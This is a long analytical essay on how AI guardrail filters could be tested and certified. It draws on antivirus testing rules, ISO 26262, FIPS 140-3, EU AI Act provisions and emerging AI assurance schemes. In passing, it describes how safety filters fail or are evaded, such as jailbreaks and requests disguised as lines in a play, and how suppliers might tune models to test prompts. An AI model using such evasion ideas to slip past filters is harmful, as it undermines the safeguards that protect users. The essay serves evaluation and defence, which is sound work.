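No supplier commissioned the AI firewall test, and SecureIQLab is paying for it. The company later sells suppliers the right to use its results in marketing. A supplier with a bad score is unlikely to buy, so the laboratory earns more if several suppliers score well. This is a potential conflict of interest, not evidence of bias, and SecureIQLab was willing to publish a very low score of 36.3% in the cloud-firewall test. However, its statement that it knows of no conflicts of interest covers only the choice of products. The sale of marketing rights appears in a different part of the plan.

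A supplier can choose which of its scores to advertise. Palo Alto Networks announces that it "dominates testing" and highlights two scores of 100% in its *SecureIQLab Report*, a web page about the cloud-firewall test. Those scores don't measure its AI firewall, which is a different product. AMTSO considers it bad faith to promote one product with another's results without disclosing the difference. It also warns about suppliers that submit an international version with strong default settings and then advertise a weaker local version. An AI firewall supplier could similarly submit a version with stronger default thresholds than the one it advertises.

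The AMTSO standard also allows a laboratory to charge for entry and to let only its paying consultancy clients preview and dispute the results. The laboratory must disclose this in the test plan and the report. Even so, a client could get its undeserved failures corrected while a rival's stayed in the results. SecureIQLab avoids this by letting every participating supplier preview and dispute the results.

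### Suppliers that don't want to take part

If suppliers could always refuse, the weakest products might never appear in a comparison. AMTSO therefore doesn't require a tester to leave out a product whose supplier objects, but a tester that lets suppliers opt out has to honour their requests. AMTSO (2025) recorded such a case in a test of security software by the laboratory MRG Effitas. After the dispute phase, Trend Micro objected to the choice of product and asked to be left out of the report. MRG Effitas agreed, the final report covered seven suppliers, and AMTSO confirmed that the test complied. Trend Micro may have had a good reason, but if suppliers can withdraw once they know their results, the published average will tend to overstate how well products on the market perform.

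SecureIQLab is stricter and accepts a withdrawal only if the product is out of scope, the product is not yet on general sale, or publishing the result would not serve the public interest. The last condition is vague, and suppliers can invoke it until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their scores. The comparison would then list the product as "Tested, not published", so readers would at least know a result exists.

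### Tuning during the test

Test cases for a hosted firewall stay secret only until testing begins, because every prompt passes through the supplier's machines and may end up in its logs. SecureIQLab's schedule leaves five weeks between the start of testing and the start of disputes, which is enough time to retrain a model. AMTSO prohibits suppliers from making changes to influence a test but allows general improvements for customers. With antivirus software, a tester can sometimes tell the two apart by comparing the tested copy with the one on sale, but a tester cannot access the model behind a hosted service. A supplier's statement that it improved prompt injection detection in June could describe either kind of change.

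A laboratory could make cheating harder by opening a second account under another name and sending the same prompts from both. If the account in the laboratory's own name got better verdicts, the supplier might be giving it special treatment. This wouldn't detect a supplier that changed its model for all customers to suit the test, so the laboratory would also have to hold back some prompts until the last day and compare their scores with those of the earlier prompts.

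The same difficulty affects retests. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* praises Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet for acknowledging a firewall test's results, updating their software within a couple of weeks and scheduling a retest. Laboratories should encourage quick repairs, which benefit customers, as long as the retest of an AI firewall includes new prompts.

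## How vehicle parts and cryptographic modules are certified

The laboratories that test AI firewalls have no pass mark, but other industries have one for components made before anyone knows which product they will go into. Carmakers approve chips and software under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. The US and Canadian governments approve cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys.

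### A chip without a car

Engineers following ISO 26262 normally start from the vehicle and work down to its parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), a guideline to the standard's first edition, uses an airbag as an example. One hazard is that the airbag inflates when it shouldn't, so the safety goal is that it inflates only in a crash that requires it. Engineers give each goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. They then choose a design, such as two independent accelerometers facing different ways and two firing circuits that must both close, and finally set requirements for individual chips and programs.

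A chip maker can't work in this order, because the same microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) may end up in airbags, brakes or windscreen wipers. The standard lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", in five steps:

1. The supplier assumes a typical use and works out what the chip would have to do to be safe in it.
2. It writes down the conditions on which this depends, called assumptions of use.
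3. It designs and tests the chip against the assumed requirements.
4. It gives the integrator a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from a German industry association, defines as the constraints and activities required for integration.
5. The integrator checks every assumption against the real system.

Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) adds that the supplier's package should contain an analysis of how the element can fail, including failures that affect several parts at once. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker's safety manual, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions.

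Suppose a company that makes airbag controllers buys such a microcontroller. The entries here are invented:

| Assumption in the safety manual | What the integrator finds | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate chip resets the microcontroller if the supply leaves 3.0–3.6 volts | The circuit has one, and it worked in a test | Yes |
| The software tests the memory at every start | The start-up code does this | Yes |
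| The system can tolerate a fault for 20 milliseconds | A false signal could fire the airbag within 10 | No |
| A second, independent channel must agree before any dangerous action | This microcontroller controls both firing circuits | No |

The chip's self-checks may need the full 20 milliseconds to find a fault, which is too slow for this airbag. The integrator could run the checks more often, if the manual allows it, or buy a faster chip. The shared microcontroller is a worse problem, because one fault in it could close both circuits and make the second accelerometer useless. The integrator would have to give the second circuit its own controller. Testing the chip alone would not have revealed either problem, because the chip does everything its supplier promised.

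For the same reason, Analog Devices, another chip maker, warns that a component's ASIL depends on the particular use. A guardrail's safety level would also depend on how it is used.

### Tests with known answers

Before 1995, each government office had to evaluate encryption products itself, and suppliers had to support every evaluation. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then set up a joint programme, which now tests modules against the FIPS 140-3 standard under the rules in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). US federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module, and the programme treats data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted.

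The supplier hires an accredited laboratory to test the module. The two governments' reviewers then check the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate, so the laboratory, which the supplier pays, doesn't have the final say. The standard has 11 areas of requirements and four levels of security. Each requirement is a statement that must be true of the module, followed by the documents the supplier must provide and the steps the tester must carry out. Some steps are physical, and NIST's suggested tools for testing a module's casing include knives, dentist's picks, a hammer and a heat gun.

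To test a module's cryptographic algorithms, the tester supplies inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit fingerprint. Every correct version turns the text "abc" into a fingerprint that begins "ba7816bf", and a single wrong bit in the output is a failure. A modest number of inputs can reveal many programming mistakes, because most mistakes in such a function corrupt nearly every output, but a mistake that affects only rare inputs can go undetected.

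### Which changes need a new test

A certificate covers named versions of a module in the operating environments where the laboratory tested it, such as a certain operating system on a certain processor. A full certificate lasts five years. The manual's May 2025 version distinguishes twelve kinds of submission, and even a grammatical correction to a module's published documentation has to go through a laboratory. These are the main ones for a module that has changed:

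| Change | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Code that doesn't affect security | Confirms this, and tests any requirements that the change touches |
| New operating environment, same module | Repeats the algorithm tests there and runs the full regression suite, which checks that existing functions still work |
| Less than 30% of the security features | Tests the affected requirements and runs a regression suite |
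| Fix for a published vulnerability | Confirms that nothing else has changed, tests the affected requirements and runs a set of regression tests |
| Anything larger | Tests the module as a new product |

The 30% limit applies separately to algorithms, services, self-tests, internal security states, and keys and other sensitive parameters. A supplier that changes two of ten services has changed 20% of its services. This measure is crude, since one bad change can ruin a module, but the laboratory also has to test everything the change affects.

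### Slow certificates and old code

Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that testing and validation have recently taken up to two years, while suppliers now release new software modules every few weeks or months. They attribute the delays to a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports only 19 completed validations under FIPS 140-3 by about February 2024, although reviews had begun in 2022. NIST responded with interim certificates, which last two years and rely more on the laboratory's work.

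The queue has since become much shorter. One Intel module that reached the end of the process in May 2026 had spent 341 days on NIST's public list, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for a testing laboratory, said the programme aimed to have no queue by mid-2026. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Modules in Process List* showed 174 modules. Only 12 were waiting for review, eight of them for less than a month. But the review still takes time. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that a module had entered the process on May 19. Six months later, NIST's list still had it at the stage of resolving reviewers' comments. Those six months exclude the laboratory's work before submission.

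Delay discourages suppliers from updating certified products. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on a security blog, examined 415 modules validated under FIPS 140-3 and found no recorded public update for 324 (78%). The figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the certificates were recent and not every module needs an update. It also doesn't show how many of the 324 have known vulnerabilities. A commenter on the post described a plausible incentive to leave bugs alone, which is that a supplier that repairs its code has to pay for another validation and wait for it.

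NIST acknowledges that a patch can invalidate the configuration the laboratory tested, so an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known vulnerability and a repaired one without a certificate. Once the repaired version has a certificate, NIST normally revokes the old version's certificate unless the supplier can show that users can avoid the vulnerability by following the module's security policy.

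Celi and colleagues have built software that checks a laboratory's evidence for gaps before a reviewer sees it, and NIST is bringing it into regular use in 2026. A person must still check that the submission makes sense, for example that nobody has entered a network switch as a software module. So far the project covers only a module's first submission. It leaves vulnerability fixes, where a delay probably does the most harm, to a later phase.

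### Where a content filter differs

These schemes work because engineers can specify exactly what a component should do, the requirements change slowly, and most of the component's failure modes are known in advance. All three conditions are hard to meet for a learned filter.

The problem of specification came up early in research on self-driving cars. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended that the standard set separate safety requirements for functions that can't be specified, instead of disqualifying them. It also recommended allowing machine learning only inside individual components, not for a whole system end to end. Guardrail models would satisfy the second recommendation, since each is a separate component with a narrow job. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concluded that some of the standard's process requirements can't apply to machine-learning software at all. *Using Machine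 Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) was more optimistic. It went through the standard's software requirements one by one, adapted them to models trained on labelled examples and proposed new requirements where it found gaps. Standards written for AI have appeared since then, but nobody has found a way to define "harmful" as exactly as SHA-256 is defined.

This limits what a known-answer test can do. It suits the shop's refund rule well because a few cases around the limit, such as $42 and $42.01, test most of what the rule does. A laboratory could also store 1,000 prompts with the verdicts a certified guardrail model gave. If the shop ran them after installation and got different verdicts, it would know it had the wrong version, prompt or threshold. It could repeat the test weekly to detect silent updates to a hosted service. But a correct verdict on one prompt is weak evidence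 about the next, so the stored prompts can identify the model without showing that it is accurate.

Requirements for cryptography change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists four revisions of the programme's guidance in 2026. Most of the changes were small clarifications, and larger ones came with notice. In April, NIST strongly recommended testing physical sources of randomness under several operating conditions and announced that this would become compulsory after December 31. The known answers for SHA-256 stay the same throughout. A filter's written requirement, such as "block jailbreaks", may also stay the same for years, but attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks for it to block, without notice.

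The third difference is that a filter can fail without anything breaking, as when it misses a request disguised as a line in a play. A chip's engineers can list faults such as a stuck memory bit, a stopped clock or a drop in voltage, estimate how often each occurs and work out which self-check would find it. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and explicitly excludes how well a working system performs. A filter could therefore go through the whole analysis and still miss half of all unsafe messages. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends a wider definition of a hazard because machine learning can cause harm without any malfunction.

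Some of a guardrail's failures can be listed, however, including crashes, timeouts, unreadable verdicts and text that it never scanned. ZVEI's category of "implicitly safe" software would fit them. It covers software that performs no specific safety function but keeps to its time limits, doesn't get stuck and handles unusual inputs, under the conditions in its safety manual. A guardrail's supplier could have these properties certified much as a car part's are, and leave the miss rate to a statistical test. This would be worth doing. Unmitigated Risk argues that the encryption in certified modules almost never breaks, and that the vulnerabilities are in the surrounding code that reads commands and files. Adapters that misread a guardrail's verdict are a similar weakness.

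### What guardrail suppliers could adopt

Written assumptions of use need no exact definition of harm, so they suit learned filters as well as fixed rules. The shop's contract already lists some, such as the permitted languages and the maximum length. A safety manual would add a way to check each one:

| Assumption | How the shop could check it |
|---|---|
| No message is longer than 8,000 characters | Send one of 9,000 and see whether the product blocks it before it reaches the filter |
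| The product blocks a message if no verdict arrives | Disconnect the filter and send a harmless message |
| The filter uses version 2.1 of the policy | Compare the installed text with the certified one |
| Traffic resembles the June sample | Review a new random sample every month |

The airbag company can do most of its checking before production starts, but the shop has to keep checking its traffic.

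Suppliers could also copy the rule that a certificate covers only named versions. This would be easy for open-weight models, but a hosted service could qualify only if its supplier kept the certified version available and unchanged.

The 30% rule is harder to copy. Retraining can change almost every number in a model but hardly any of its verdicts, so counting changed numbers would be pointless. Counting changed verdicts would be better, but even if the verdict changed on only 1% of the test messages, all of those messages could concern self-harm. A laboratory would have to treat a retrained model as a new product, at least until there is a reliable way to predict which verdicts will change.

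NIST's quick route for fixing vulnerabilities requires the laboratory to establish that the supplier has changed nothing else. The laboratory can't establish this for a retrained model, but it can if the supplier leaves the model unchanged and puts a simple rule in front of it to block a new jailbreak. The laboratory could read the rule, try it on the attack and on a set of safe messages, and approve it within days. The supplier could then retrain the model in time for the next full test.

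## Standards and certification schemes for AI components

Certifying a guardrail takes written requirements, someone to test the guardrail against them, and a reason for buyers to trust the tester. Makers of cryptographic modules have had all of this for decades, most recently under FIPS 140-3. Standards bodies and certifiers have set up several schemes for AI in the past few years, but most of them assess a company, a model or a whole system rather than a component such as a guardrail.

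### From a standard to a mark

Europe's standards bodies define conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils "specified requirements". In CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a requirement can be any "need or expectation that is stated", detailed or general. A product usually gets its certificate in five steps:

1. A standards body publishes the requirements. ISO and IEC do this worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. None of them issues certificates.
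2. The same standard or a separate one sets out a test method.
3. A laboratory runs the test. The standard for competent laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025.
4. A certifier reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. Certifiers of products follow ISO/IEC 17065, and certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1.
5. The supplier may then display a mark.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks laboratories and certifiers. International agreements let a buyer in one country rely on a certificate issued in another.

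Accreditation shows that a laboratory can measure properly. If the requirement is weak, a competent laboratory will pass a poor filter.

Certifiers can assess a product, a process, an organisation, a person or a claim, and buyers can easily confuse these. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. BSI, Britain's national standards body, advertises in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that it certified the cybersecurity company Darktrace to this standard. The certificate shows that an auditor examined Darktrace's procedures for managing AI, but not how many attacks its products catch.

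### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and IEC are writing the 42119 series of standards on testing AI. Part 2 covers testing techniques over an AI system's whole life, and part 3 covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods. MLCommons reports that both have reached the publication stage and cite its benchmarks as examples. The two parts apply to every kind of AI, so their guidance is general.

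Part 8 would be the most useful for guardrails. It covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which people or models try to make a system misbehave, for systems that generate text from a text prompt. Singapore proposed it, and an ISO/IEC committee considered it at a meeting there in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). In June ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, which means a working group has a draft. The draft must then go through review and voting, which usually take years.

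The proposal mentions chatbots, summaries and code generation as typical uses. The definition might also cover a guardrail model that reads a prompt and outputs "unsafe", though this use was apparently not considered.

Part 8 won't contain a pass mark. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, the proposal that BSI published for comment, describes a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that won't fix details such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could therefore test 50 prompts and another 5,000. If neither saw a failure, the first could rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and the second rates above about 0.06%. The proposal aims to make results comparable, which will be difficult if laboratories can choose such different sample sizes.

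MLCommons argues that bodies such as ISO should agree on broad objectives, and that benchmark makers should turn them into metrics that can change as fast as AI does. This is reasonable, since an international committee could not realistically approve a new set of jailbreaks every month. But it leaves the benchmark's owner to decide how many failures are acceptable, which is the most contentious decision.

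### AILuminate's hidden prompts and grades

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark tests general-purpose chat systems on 12 categories of hazard. For each language, MLCommons wrote 12,000 public prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. It has published results for English and French. Guardrail benchmarks could also use separate sets of public practice prompts and private test prompts.

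The grade depends on how often a system gives a violating reply compared with a reference system. The last two columns are worked examples:

| Grade | Violating replies | If the reference's rate is 2% | If the reference's rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of replies | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | Under 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1–3% | 0.5–1.5% |
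| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Over 3% | Over 1.5% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 6% | Over 3% |

A chat system with a rate of 2% would fall from Good to Fair if MLCommons switched to the better reference system, even though the chat system hadn't changed. Switching to a better reference is useful for pushing an industry to improve, but a contract that required "Good" would also have to name the reference system.

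Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit, and 12,000 prompts are barely enough to test whether a system's violation rate is below that limit of 0.1%. If the grade depends on the measured rate, a system can give up to 11 violating replies and still be graded Excellent. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has a 46% chance of giving 11 or fewer. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 0.1%, MLCommons would have to allow no more than six. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately. If the prompts are spread evenly, each hazard has about 1,000, and even with no violating replies, the 95% upper bound on the true rate for that hazard is 0.3%.

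A group of AI models identifies which replies are violations. MLCommons built this evaluator by fine-tuning and combining open safety models, which do much the same job as guardrail models. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, a chat system that produced no violations would have a measured violation rate of about 0.1%.

AILuminate doesn't test guardrails on their own. An integrator could run it on the same main model with two different guardrails and compare the results, but the comparison would apply only to that main model. The grades depend only on violating replies, so a system that refused every request would be graded Excellent. The test covers only single exchanges, so it misses hazards that develop over a conversation. A separate draft benchmark measures how much less safe a system becomes when someone tries to jailbreak it.

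### Certificates that companies can buy

In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

The language-model scheme tests a model that a client has adapted for its own use. BSI says its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* provides independent testing in realistic use cases against "clearly defined, measurable criteria", but classes the service as an assessment, not a certification. The shop in the earlier examples could presumably have its support agent tested this way with all the filters in place. The results would help the shop but would be of little use to another company that used the same input filter with a different main model.

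The risk-management scheme examines how a company identifies and controls the risks of an AI product. The biometric scheme serves the EU's AI Act, under which BSI is accredited to assess systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions or sort people by physical or behavioural traits (BSI). Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of a biometric identification system has to use an outside assessor if it can't rely on the EU's official standards. Most providers of other stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own systems.

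BSI also offers an older service that verifies a supplier's claims about an AI system's performance, bias and robustness. BSI's description doesn't exclude guardrails, so this may be the closest thing on the market to a guardrail certificate. BSI won't sell consultancy and certification to the same client where that could create a conflict of interest, a stricter rule than AMTSO's for antivirus testers.

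AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers AI agents. BSI offers certification for it, which involves an independent audit and tests of an agent's safety, security, reliability and operational controls. On September 22, 2026, the software company Credo AI announced that it had built the standard into its product to help customers prepare for an audit. Credo AI calls AIUC-1 the first standard for agents, but the company has a commercial interest in the scheme.

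An audit of the shop's agent could cover the component that checks refunds, which public guardrail rankings leave out. But the certificate would apply to the agent, not the component, so an airline that bought the same component from the supplier would need its own audit.

Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect everything from cars to lifts, will open a joint scheme in 2027. According to Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, they have finished a pilot with a software company, a state police force and a care-sector project. Clients will be able to choose from three certificates:

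| Certificate | What TÜV does |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Checks basic quality and safety requirements for systems that aren't high-risk |
| AI Risk Coverage | Examines documents and visits the supplier to see how it limits particular risks |
| AI Assurance | Also tests selected properties, such as how the system handles unexpected inputs |

TÜV will use the pilot to settle the final criteria. A guardrail supplier might qualify, since a guardrail model is an AI system. But two guardrails with TÜV certificates could have passed quite different examinations. Hesse is right that a certificate has to show what the examiner checked.

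### Britain's decision to start with the assessors

The British government has concentrated on the people who assess AI. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), calls certification of AI products "beyond the scope of this work" and gives no reason. It adds that DSIT's plans would complement a product scheme if one emerged.

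It does give reasons for postponing two other options. One was to certify the procedures that assessors use, such as an audit for bias. DSIT's objections were:

- Certification can be slow and expensive. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.
- Assessors combine procedures differently for each client.
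- Experts still disagree about the best methods, and a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.
- A certificate fixes a procedure at one moment, so firms would find it harder to improve their methods.

The other option was to accredit assessment firms, but DSIT found too few standards to accredit them against. Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to guardrails, which have no agreed definition of harm and change far more often than auditing procedures.

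DSIT therefore chose to build a profession first, with recognised skills and eventually certification or registration for individuals. It had reason to worry about quality, since no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates for AI assessors. DSIT also cites a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. The drawback is that well-trained assessors still have no agreed limit to apply to a filter.

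The government has since carried out parts of the plan. In June 2026 it launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement. In September it asked the public which testing problems it should tackle first, with answers due by October 9. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) explains that buyers need to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far those results apply to their own setting. As a national measurement institute that does not sell guardrails, the laboratory is well placed to work on all three.

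### When a filter is a "safety component" in EU law

The EU's AI Act has its own, narrower definition of a safety component. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how a July 2026 amendment changed it. A component of a product or AI system now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
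- Its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies, including in its sales materials. A supplier could bring a filter under the definition by advertising it as protection against self-harm. If the supplier sold the same filter to keep a brand's chatbot polite, only the effects of a failure could bring it under the definition.

Lawmakers wanted to narrow the term "safety component". Under their amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar ends do not have a safety function. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reports that, under the European Commission's earlier draft guidelines, most smart home appliances would not be high-risk if a failure caused only discomfort or a higher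 energy bill.

Meeting the definition has few consequences unless the component is also part of a high-risk use. Under Article 6 and the Act's annexes, this mainly means products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and infrastructure such as the water supply. Here is how the rules would probably apply to five filters:

| Filter | Safety component under the Act? | High-risk? |
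|---|---|---|
| Blocks insults in a shop's support agent | No | No |
| Stops the same agent from giving advice on self-harm | Probably | No, because a shop's support agent isn't a listed use |
| Blocks dangerous doses in medical software that needs outside assessment | Yes | Probably |
| Stops an agent from sending dangerous commands to a waterworks | Yes | Probably |
| Protects the waterworks only against cyberattacks | No, because a recital in the Act excludes this | No |

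These answers apply to a learned filter. A list of banned words generally isn't an AI system under the Act, because people wrote all its rules. The list could still be part of a high-risk system, whose provider would have to show that the whole system complies.

### What suppliers and providers owe each other

Article 25 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires third parties that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For the medical software, this could include the filter's test results, its known weaknesses and notice of updates. The article sets no limit on errors, so an agreement could satisfy it without committing the supplier to any miss rate.

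Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that downloads an open guardrail for its medical software may therefore have nobody obliged to answer its questions, but it remains responsible for the whole product. If a manufacturer sells a safety component as part of its own product under its own name, Article 25 generally treats the manufacturer as the component's provider. The company that supplied the component then has little legal reason to seek a certificate.

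A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that wasn't foreseen in the provider's first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the maker of the medical software replaces its dose filter with one that misses more dangerous answers. This would probably be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't provide for a replacement. A maker that expected to change suppliers could describe the replacement in that assessment, with the tests that any new filter must pass.

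A hospital that replaced the filter itself would run a greater legal risk, because under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

### Late standards and later dates

EU certification against legal requirements depends on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law, but only once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard.

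Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards are late. According to the European Parliament, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products as a safety component from August 2, 2028. Some new provisions on safety components also apply only from the later date (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*). The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's duties, so the obligations for medical software could still shrink.

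EN 18286, one of the expected standards, came out in July 2026 and covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertises that the standard provides a presumption of conformity. But two days earlier, BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) said the Official Journal didn't yet cite it, so the announcement was at best premature. In any case, the standard is about how a company works, so a provider could follow it and still choose a poor filter.

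One rule about filters already applies. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those that lack adequate safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material. The amendment's recitals list prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards, which must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the danger. A provider of an image generator therefore needs evidence that its filters work. A certificate from an independent laboratory would help, but the law does not require one or set a maximum miss rate.

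### A minimum based on common practice

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards without waiting for a standards body. It defines the kinds of attack that a leading AI model's safeguards should withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) explains that all of the defences the standard relies on are already in use at leading developers. A developer that falls short therefore can't argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

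FAR.AI emphasises that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. The standard covers a base set of known techniques, and FAR.AI intends to raise it as attacks and defences change. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI they buy to meet this minimum standard, or use the standard to decide which models need closer testing.

Its method could help with the most difficult part of a guardrail standard, which is setting the minimum performance. A group of buyers could require every guardrail to catch any type of attack that several competing products already catch without blocking too many safe messages. Each requirement would be achievable because several products already meet it, but the minimum could be too low, since it would omit any type of attack that all the products miss. The standard would also need a limit on false alarms.

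FAR.AI's standard applies to a model together with its filters and monitors, so a product could pass because the main model refuses well, even if its input filter contributes nothing. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report with seven recommendations, also covers the combined system. It starts from the lack of an agreed way to judge or compare such safeguards.

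### Outside auditors for six companies

In the United States, six companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline carries out an accord that the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes in *What's In A Name?*

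The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the auditors will have no common requirements to check, though they could use general auditing standards. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accounting body ICAEW, thinks such standards can apply to AI but acknowledges a debate about whether they are enough.

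An audit could examine how Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI test and update their guardrail models, if the new standards require it. It would still assess the company's controls, so an integrator couldn't treat a good result as a certificate for a model such as Llama Guard.

### Whether a guardrail can get its own certificate

| Scheme | What it assesses | Against what | Who assesses | Status in December 2026 | Open to a guardrail alone? |
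|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Management standard | Accredited certifiers | Available | No, only to its supplier |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Text-generating systems | Qualitative objectives | Nobody yet | In development | Perhaps, as a test method |
| AILuminate | A chat system | A reference system | MLCommons | Available | No |
| BSI's performance assessment | An AI system | The supplier's claims | BSI | Available | Possibly |
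| BSI's language-model assessment | A client's adapted model | Measurable criteria | BSI | Launched in October | Not designed for it |
| AIUC-1 | An agent | AIUC-1 | Auditors, including BSI | Available | No |
| TÜV's certificates | An AI system | TÜV's criteria | TÜV organisations | Starts in 2027 | Possibly |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The Act's requirements | The provider or an outside body | Starts in December 2027 | Only if it is high-risk |
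| Minimal Standard for Safeguards | A model with its safeguards | Defences already in use | FAR.AI | Version 1.0, no certificate | No |
| White House accord | A company's controls | Standards due in January | Outside auditors | Auditors due by December 31 | No |

None of these schemes certifies a guardrail as a separate product against requirements written for guardrails. BSI's performance assessment comes closest, but it is based on the supplier's own claims, so two filters that passed might not be interchangeable. The same was true of NSS Labs' tests of documented features.

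Laboratories and certifiers are available, and accreditation bodies know how to supervise them, but they lack a document that sets maximum miss and false alarm rates for a guardrail with a stated job, such as screening customers' messages in English. Several shops with similar support agents could agree on a first version without a standards body and require it in their purchase orders, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to pay for testing.

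## What happens to a safety claim when a component is replaced

If a group of shops agreed on maximum error rates, two suppliers' filters could both earn the same certificate. Whether a shop could then swap one for the other without further work depends on what it has claimed about its whole agent and which tests support that claim.

In aviation and nuclear power, companies set out such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, adapted the method to AI after reviewing 112 studies. A safety case has three parts, shown here for the shop's support agent:

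- The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "at most 2% of harmful requests get past both input filters".
- The evidence consists of facts such as test results. The shop tested filter A, version 3, together with a second filter, version 1, and 1% of harmful requests got past both.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it is that the test requests were a large random sample of the kind the shop receives.

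The evidence is about particular versions. This causes little trouble with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, but AI products often depend on models that another company can update at any time. Lee and colleagues write that such changes "invalidate static evidence". This is true in general, but a given change invalidates only some of the evidence:

| Evidence | New input filter | New main model | New policy text for the filter | New threshold |
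|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter's error rates | Lapses | Holds | Lapses | Recalculate |
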